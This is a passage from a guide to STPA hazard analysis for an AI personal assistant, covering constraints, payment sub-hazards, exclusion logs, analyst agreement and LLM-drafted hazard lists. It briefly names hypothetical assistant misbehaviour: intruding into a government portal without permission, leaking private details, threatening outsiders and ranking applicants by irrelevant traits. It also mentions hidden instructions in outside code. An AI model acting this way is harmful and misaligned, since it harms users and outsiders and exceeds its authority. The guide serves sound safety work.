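| SC-7 | The assistant must not threaten outsiders or mislead them about who is contacting them or what that person wants | The company must tell the outsider, and the assistant must withdraw any booking or claim |
| SC-8 | The assistant must complete each legitimate request or tell the user in time to find another way | The assistant must tell the user at once and help limit the damage |

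The constraints do not specify a design. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. Either might help satisfy SC-6, so the constraint does not require a particular one.

Some constraints can conflict. Suppose a user asks for a concert ticket, and tickets go on sale while the user is on a flight and can't be reached. If the assistant buys one on terms the user hasn't accepted, it violates SC-6. If it waits, the tickets may sell out and it violates SC-8. The user could avoid the conflict by accepting terms in advance, such as any seat for up to $80. But if the cheapest seat costs $85, the assistant has to violate one of the constraints, and the team must decide whether L-3 or L-6 matters more. Protecting the money would be sensible for a concert. The last seat on a flight to see a dying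 parent might justify the opposite choice, so the team could let users set a different rule for urgent purchases.

### Refining the payment hazard

The team refines only H-6, because payments have many details that software can check. Following the aircraft example, it lists the factors to control to prevent the hazard: what the assistant buys, how much it pays, when and how often it buys, and whether the user can undo the purchase.

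| Sub-hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|
| H-6.1: the item or quantity differs from what the user accepted | The order must match the accepted item and quantity |
| H-6.2: the total, with delivery, tax and currency charges, exceeds what the user accepted | The charge must not exceed the accepted total by more than *X*% |
| H-6.3: the payment recurs although the user accepted only one | Each acceptance must lead to at most one charge, unless the user accepted a schedule |
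| H-6.4: the assistant places the order after the user's acceptance has gone out of date | The assistant must order within *Y* hours of acceptance or ask again |
| H-6.5: the user cannot return the item although they expected to be able to | The user must know the return terms before accepting |

Engineers will choose *X* and *Y* later. H-6.3 covers both the trial that renews and a shop's page that stops responding after the assistant has placed an order. If the assistant orders again, the user may pay twice.

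Software outside the model could enforce several of these constraints. Doshi and colleagues propose that such software block some of an agent's actions, require others, allow others without asking, and refer the rest to the user. For purchases, it could block a charge above the accepted total and require a notice to the user after every order. It could also allow a repeat order on identical terms but ask the user about a new seller.

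### The log of exclusions and assumptions

Each exclusion in the log names who could suffer the loss and who approved leaving it out:

| Exclusion | Reason | Who could lose | Approved by | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-1: the company's revenue, reputation and legal standing | Almost every hazard would trace to them | The company | Chief executive | At the annual business review |
| E-2: distress that disrupts life for less than two weeks | The list would fill with ordinary disappointments | Users and recipients | Clinical adviser | After three months of complaints |
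| E-3: opportunities lost because of true information | L-4 already covers the disclosure | The person the information is about | Head of privacy | Before release |
| E-4: harm from internal tests | The testing team is doing its own analysis | Operators of outside websites | Head of testing | Before any test with live web access |

E-3 exists because of how the team worded L-5. Suppose a user asks the assistant to email a future landlord about moving in a week late. The assistant searches the inbox, finds that the user has just lost their job, and gives this as the reason. The landlord lets the flat to someone else. The disclosure counts under L-4, but losing the flat does not count under L-5, because what the landlord learned was true.

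The exclusion doesn't remove any protection, since SC-5 would prevent both the disclosure and its consequence. But it makes the disclosure look less serious than it was, which matters if the team later ranks its findings. Removing "through reliance on false information" from L-5 would solve this and follow the handbook's advice that the definition of a loss should not include its cause.

The team also records what it has assumed and what would change if it were wrong:

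| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| A-1: users are adults | Purchases need a parent's approval, and L-2 may need a lower threshold |
| A-2: the email provider gives the assistant only the access the user granted | The assistant could reveal messages it should never have been able to read |
| A-3: users know whom their friends and relatives would tell about private matters | A user could approve a disclosure that harms somebody else |
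| A-4: "repeatedly" in H-4 means on at least four days in a month | The team may miss slower patterns or flag harmless ones |

A-1 is the easiest to doubt. The fictional company limits its assistant to people aged 18 and older, as OpenAI did when it launched dots, but a child can still pick up a parent's unlocked phone. When the team tests the assistant against H-2, H-3 and H-4, it should therefore include messages that a child might write.

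A-3 is harder to fix because software can ask the user before it reveals a friend's illness, but it usually cannot ask the friend. A cautious company could forbid the assistant to pass on other people's health details at all, but the assistant would then fail some users who have good reasons to share them, such as someone arranging care for a parent.

### Changing one choice at a time

The email to the landlord is a useful test of how much the analysis depends on the team's choices. In the original version, H-5 covers the email.

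When the team puts the user inside the system boundary, the six losses stay the same, but the team can now list states of the user as hazards. It adds "the user accepts a payment without reading its terms" and "the user lets the assistant send an email without reading the draft". The second hazard would also cover the email to the landlord, and inverting it gives the constraint that the user must read every draft. The company cannot enforce this constraint, and might treat the leak as the user's mistake.

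Moving the user inside the system boundary also has a benefit, because the team would then examine the user's commands. It might find that disconnecting an email account does not stop the assistant from sending a message it has already scheduled. A team that kept the user outside could still find this problem, but only if it treated the disconnection as an event the product must respond to.

A version restricted to travel booking discusses only trips, stores only travellers' details and writes only to hotels and airlines. It has no access to the inbox, so it could not have learned about the lost job, and it has no reason to write to a landlord. We can drop H-2 and H-4 only if software outside the model enforces the restriction. Otherwise, a lonely user could still talk to the travel assistant every night for a month. L-2 stays because H-7 still applies, as the assistant could send threatening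 messages to a hotel's staff.

H-3 stays because a traveller can still describe a heart attack. The other hazards become easier to specify. For example, H-1 might become "the assistant gives an entry requirement that does not match the current rules for the traveller's passport", and H-8 might become "the assistant leaves a requested trip unbooked without telling the traveller".

A narrow product may also allow stronger checks. Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of their calendar agent and used software to search all its possible sequences of actions up to a fixed length. The software quickly found a sequence that leaked private data in an email when the agent had no rules, but found none after the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The guarantee depends on someone labelling the private data correctly, which would itself be difficult for an assistant that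 can discuss any topic.

Limiting the assistant to travel would remove most of what the product does. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that OpenAI also advertises dots for scheduling meetings, helping with budgets and writing software.

**Dropping losses below a catastrophic threshold.** Suppose the team counts only incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion, the thresholds in California's SB 53. L-2, L-4, L-5 and L-6 would drop off the list, and only the largest cases of L-1 and L-3 would remain.

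H-2 stays, because a user could ask for help with an attack on a crowd. H-1 stays if somebody on the team imagines a user who runs a chemical plant. H-6 stays only if more than $1 billion in small overcharges from one faulty update counts as a single incident rather than many separate ones.

Removing L-4 also removes H-5, because H-5 has no prospect of causing mass casualties. Neither the email to the landlord nor an email giving a violent man his former partner's address would then violate any constraint.

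### How the choices affect later work

In STPA's third step, analysts examine each control action for four types of problem: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Suppose the assistant has ten control actions: answering the user, saving a memory, deleting a memory, watching the inbox, sending an email, watching prices, placing an order, cancelling an order, submitting a form and asking for approval. The analysts then have a grid of

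10 control actions × 4 types = 40 cells

Checking each cell against all eight hazards takes 320 checks. Placing the user inside the system boundary adds four control actions: approving a request, changing the assistant's permissions, correcting a memory and disconnecting an account. The travel assistant has only eight control actions because it does not watch the inbox or submit general forms. The figures for the catastrophic version are based on the assumption that H-1, H-2 and H-6 all stay.

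| Version | Losses | Hazards | Control actions | Cells | Checks | Does a hazard cover the landlord email? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 8 | 10 | 40 | 320 | Yes |
| User inside the boundary | 6 | 10 | 14 | 56 | 560 | Yes, but the user may get the blame |
| Travel booking only | 6 | 6 | 8 | 32 | 192 | The product cannot send it |
| Catastrophic losses only | 2 | 3 | 10 | 40 | 120 | No |

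At two minutes a check, the original version would take nearly 11 hours and the catastrophic version four. Saving seven hours is a small benefit for a company with many users, considering how many losses the catastrophic version leaves out. The user's place in the analysis makes a larger difference, adding about eight hours.

These totals are rough. The fourth type of problem applies only to actions that continue over time, which here are watching the inbox and watching prices. The other eight actions leave that cell empty, so the original version needs 32 cells and 256 checks. But a cell can contain several unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas find six for a single aircraft braking command, in a table they describe as partial. At that rate, ten control actions would produce 60 unsafe ones, and the analysts would have to explain in the fourth step how each could happen.

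Sub-hazards also add work. If the team replaced H-6 with its five sub-hazards throughout the full grid, it would have 12 hazards and 480 checks instead of 320. Most of the extra checks would be pointless. Deleting a memory, for example, seldom affects the price of an order. The team could instead use the sub-hazards only for placing and cancelling orders. Those two actions have eight cells, so eight checks against H-6 would become 40 checks against its sub-hazards, and the total would rise from 320 to 352.

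## Checking and revising the definitions

The team in the worked example ended up with eight hazards, and it would like to know how many it missed. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, defines the quality of a safety analysis as a fraction:

*Q* = safety issues the analysis found / all safety issues in the system

The team doesn't know how many issues there are in total. Siddique argues that nobody can confirm before release that an analysis is complete, because new kinds of failure show up only through incidents, often years after the design decisions. Analysts therefore need indirect evidence, such as whether other people arrive at the same entries and whether known harms fit the lists.

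### Agreement between analysts

Carlucci and colleagues expect other analysts to find different hazards, and describe their own results as "one defensible application of each method". Some differences are harmless. For example, one analyst may write a single hazard about false facts where another writes three, for doses, deadlines and prices. A difference is more serious if only one analyst thinks of people applying to rent a flat from a landlord who uses the assistant to choose a tenant. Merging the lists and debating the differences is safer than voting, which would drop that entry even though it may be the most useful one on either list.

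There is little evidence on how much STPA analysts differ. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the results of several people who analyse the same system independently, but leaves that test to others. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, examined whether the same analysts got the same results when they repeated an analysis, and how well those results matched a reference. STPA found more risks than two other methods, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate, and the other two methods did no better.

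In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and Stanton compared 180 hours of analyses that thirty experts produced using three methods for investigating accidents, including CAST, which shares STPA's theory. Agreement between the experts was weak to moderate for all three methods, though significantly higher for CAST than for the others. Accident investigators start from a known loss, so agreement could well be lower in the first step of STPA, where analysts choose the losses themselves. None of these studies concerns language models, and nobody appears to have measured how closely separate teams agree on the losses and hazards of an assistant.

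Weak agreement is a good reason to use more than one analyst. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested another risk assessment method against an expert analysis. Individual participants did poorly, but their pooled results were significantly better.

Two separate lists also allow a rough estimate of what both analysts missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times. If two analysts list *n*₁ and *n*₂ hazards and have *m* in common, the same arithmetic gives

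estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose one analyst lists eight hazards and another lists six, with four in common. The estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. Together they have found ten, so about two are missing. The real total is probably higher, because the formula assumes that the analysts work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Colleagues with the same training tend to overlook the same things. With lists this short, one more match would change the estimate a lot, so a low estimate of missing hazards doesn't justify ending the search.

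Any figure for agreement between analysts also depends heavily on how someone decides which entries match. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, which compares analyses by different language models, found that matching entries by shared words gave agreement figures 43 to 61 percentage points lower than matching them by meaning.

### Lists drafted by language models

A language model can produce another list within minutes, as one did for the hiking chatbot, but the list may not be any good. In an early test described in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) gave ChatGPT the handbook and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. It listed component failures, such as a malfunction in the thermal control system. Thomas pointed out that the system was the whole satellite and asked again. The new list still consisted of component failures, though it came with an assurance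 that it followed the guidance.

Thomas needed 22 prompts and about two hours to get two acceptable hazards. Thomas estimates that a person who has learned the method usually takes 10 to 20 minutes, with one to three rounds of expert review. That estimate comes from teaching STPA rather than from a parallel trial, and Thomas deliberately used simple prompts. The more lasting worry is that most of the wrong answers would have looked reasonable to a team new to STPA.

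Human experts also mistake component-level causes for hazards. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's work with published analyses by human experts. One of those analyses, on automatic emergency braking, lists a missing or inaccurate sensor signal as a hazard. By the handbook's tests, this is a component-level cause, so a model that matched the list perfectly would have copied the error.

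Qi and colleagues found ChatGPT inadequate when it worked without experts, but concluded that experts who worked with it through repeated exchanges might do better than experts alone. Prompts written specifically for STPA made the results more relevant, though ChatGPT tended to leave more out. The experiments mainly concerned unsafe control actions, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can choose losses.

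Later results are mixed. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, report that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, failed to use systems thinking or build on their own earlier answers. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, got better hazard lists by giving the model a reviewed description of the system to start from. In one limited manufacturing case, this method took less expert effort than a workshop but produced a less complete list than experts did by themselves.

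The tool described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* constrains the model further. Ordinary software creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action, and the model must either fill the slot or explain why the combination does not apply. This prevents the model from skipping a combination, but only after the first step, in which the model writes the losses, hazards and control structure freely. Software cannot list every possible stakeholder in the same way. If the model omits the people applying for the landlord's flat at the first step, the analysis will leave them out even when every slot is complete.

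The researchers also applied STPA to the tool itself. The hazards they found included releasing a report with unresolved errors and mixing results from different model versions in a single analysis. They used these and other findings to derive eight rules for running the tool, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. A separate set of 21 rules governs how the model writes an analysis, for example by forbidding invented standards. On 20 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the 21 rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2.

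*Who Analyses the Analyser?* also found that the choice of model greatly affects the results. Given the same instructions and the same three conventional systems, including an infusion pump, the tersest of five models listed 45 unsafe control actions per system and the most thorough listed 183. Practising safety engineers have not scored the results, so it is not known whether the longer lists are better.

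The analysis also depends on the description that the team gives the model. When the researchers shortened the tool's description of itself and left out one of the tool's parts, the analysis omitted the issue connected with that part. Stronger models sometimes went beyond the description. In a test on a code-review tool, they identified the danger of hidden instructions in outside code, which was not in the description. If a team forgets to mention its assistant's memory, the model might still identify a hazard about the wrong child's weight, but the team shouldn't count on that.

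Developers have since released stronger models than most of those in these tests, so the error rates are probably out of date. Siddique's concern is how a model's draft affects the engineers who read it, and a better model would not remove that problem. Engineers who start from a draft tend to think in its categories and to doubt any hazard it doesn't list. Siddique estimates that they spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking the draft, which leaves less for finding what it missed. These effects multiply, so if framing, checking, self-doubt and a shortened schedule each left an engineer with 80% of their ability to find new hazards, together they would leave 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

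The 80% is invented for illustration, and Siddique's 60% to 70% is an estimate based on research into automation in general. Siddique proposes a theory but reports no new experiment. Still, the precaution it suggests takes little effort in the first step, where the lists are short. The analysts can list stakeholders, losses and hazards themselves before they see a draft, and then ask a model what is missing.

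### Comparing the lists with known harms

Analysts can also test their lists against harms that other people have recorded. They take each entry in an incident database or a taxonomy of harms and write down which loss and which hazard it belongs to. An entry without both is a gap. Here are five entries mapped to the personal assistant in the worked example:

| Known harm | Loss | Hazard | Result |
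|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot agrees with a user's delusion for weeks | L-2 | H-4 | Covered |
| An agent breaks into a government data portal | L-3, if the operator has to pay for repairs | None | Missing hazard |
| A landlord asks the assistant to rank applicants, and it marks down those with foreign names | None | None | Missing loss and hazard |
| The assistant writes a post that demeans an ethnic group | L-2, but only for a recipient with lasting distress | None | Missing hazard, and the loss is too narrow |
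| Answers about medicines are less accurate in some languages | L-1 | H-1 | Covered |

The team's list of stakeholders omits the applicants whom the assistant ranks. L-5 doesn't protect them because it covers only users and recipients who rely on false information, and applicants neither use the assistant nor receive a message from it. The team could extend L-5 to anyone who loses an opportunity because of the assistant's output. A matching hazard would be "the assistant ranks people by a characteristic that has no bearing on the decision".

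For the portal, the team could add "the assistant enters or changes an outside system without its operator's permission". The team had left internal tests to another group, but that exclusion does not cover a released assistant that submits forms on outside websites.

For each match, the team should also ask whether the constraint, as the company tests it, would have prevented the harm. For example, less accurate answers in some languages fit H-1, but a company that tested its constraint only in English would miss the problem. If the team decides that a gap is not worth filling, the entry belongs in the log of exclusions.

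This comparison can only find harms that somebody has already seen or imagined. An incident enters a database after someone notices it, connects it with an AI system and reports it. A taxonomy contains what its compilers documented or thought of. Siddique adds that companies tend to keep their incident records private because of liability and intellectual property. An unreleased tool has no incidents, although the team most needs the information when the tool is released.

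Qi and colleagues sort risks by whether the analysts know of them and whether they are part of the general knowledge a language model learns from. A database, a taxonomy and a language model can all help analysts find widely known risks they overlooked. Agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because language models learn from much of the same published material that the other two draw on. For risks specific to the product, analysts have to talk to the people affected and watch how they use it in a trial. Some risks will be unknown to everyone until after release.

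### What the SAE standard asks for

Outsiders can check an analysis against J3307, the SAE standard on STPA. Practitioners from more than 47 companies developed it over five years (Vernacchia, 2025, *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard*). It sets out what an analysis must contain, while a companion document, J3187, recommends how to do the work. For each part of STPA's four steps, J3307 gives the objectives, the activities and the deliverables that the team must document. A team that claims to comply therefore needs a written record of its first step.

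SAE International's *SAE J3307* also covers who takes part in the analysis, the role of an experienced facilitator, and what happens before and after the analysis. It includes an example implementation plan, which sets out how a team will run the project. Its statement of purpose covers flaws that arise at any stage of a system's life, including operation, and operating assumptions that can lead to losses, so a list of hazards that nobody revisits after release would fit that purpose badly.

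An auditor can use the standard to check that the lists exist and that each entry has the required evidence. When Thomas and Young audited the government project that scored zero on most items, they traced its problems to the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training in STPA, and an implementation plan covering reviews, participation and quality assurance. The engineers were talented, and without the audit the sponsor might have concluded that STPA did not work.

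Thomas helped develop STPA, so the audit should be read narrowly. It shows that the team did not carry out the method properly, but it cannot show that a proper analysis would have succeeded. By contrast, Thomas and Young mention a US Air Force team that trained in STPA and applied it in one to two weeks, before test flights of an aircraft flown by AI.

An analysis can also comply with the standard and still be incomplete. The team in the worked example could document every loss, hazard and link it identified, pass an audit and still have forgotten the landlord's applicants. An auditor would notice the omission only by asking who else the assistant affects, which takes knowledge of the product as well as of the standard.

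### When to reopen the first step

Rismani and colleagues describe STPA as a cycle that analysts repeat throughout a technology's life, and count continued monitoring for new hazards among the main benefits of PHASE. Repeating the analysis matters more for an assistant than for most products, because a company can change the assistant's behavior overnight. Carlucci and colleagues require safeguards to match the capabilities of the deployed model "at all times". A company that updates its model every month cannot meet that constraint by reviewing its hazards once a year.

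The team should therefore decide in advance which events will reopen the first step:

| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| The assistant gets a new tool | Whether it can now cause a loss that used to require a person to act, and who is at the other end of the tool |
| The assistant gets memory, or keeps memories for longer | Whether a mistake or a private detail can carry over from one conversation to another |
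| A new group starts using it, such as teenagers or hospital staff | Whether the thresholds for losses and the assumptions about users still hold |
| The developer updates the model | Whether the assistant can now do things that the team excluded because it was bad at them |
| An incident fits no loss or no hazard | Which stakeholder or system state the team overlooked, and whether similar cases are missing too |

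A new group of users may arrive without any decision by the company or change to the product. If teenagers start using an assistant meant for adults, assumption A-1 in the worked example fails. The *STPA Handbook* covers using STPA to find leading indicators, early signs that risk is increasing. The team could treat a rise in conversations about homework as such a sign and set the level at which it will reopen the analysis.

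A company that rents its model from a developer may not know when the developer updates it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* warns that hosted models can change without notice, and its tool records which model and settings produced each analysis. The company could require notice in its contract and run the same test conversations every week. A sudden change in the answers would be a reason to review the hazards.

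Other changes are too gradual to set off any of these triggers. Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine into something dangerous, and found that such variations can slowly weaken safeguards. For example, staff who check an assistant's flagged conversations might spend a little less time on each one every month. No single month's change would trigger a review, so the team also needs a fixed review date.

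A team that reopens the first step can keep most of its earlier work. Suppose the personal assistant gets a tool for bank transfers, which adds one control action and one hazard. The third step then requires 396 checks (11 actions × 4 types × 9 hazards) instead of 320. At two minutes each, the extra 76 checks would take about two and a half hours. Adding a new loss could take longer, because the team has to check whether each existing hazard could lead to it.

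These savings depend on up-to-date links between entries. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) points out that the links from an analysis to the software are often missing, especially when teams keep the analysis in Word or Excel. It proposes writing the analysis as code, so that engineers can use version control to see who changed an entry and when. If the team widened L-5 to include the landlord's applicants, it could quickly find every hazard and constraint linked to that loss. The company could stop the assistant from ranking applicants until the team had checked those entries, provided somebody had the authority to switch that use off.
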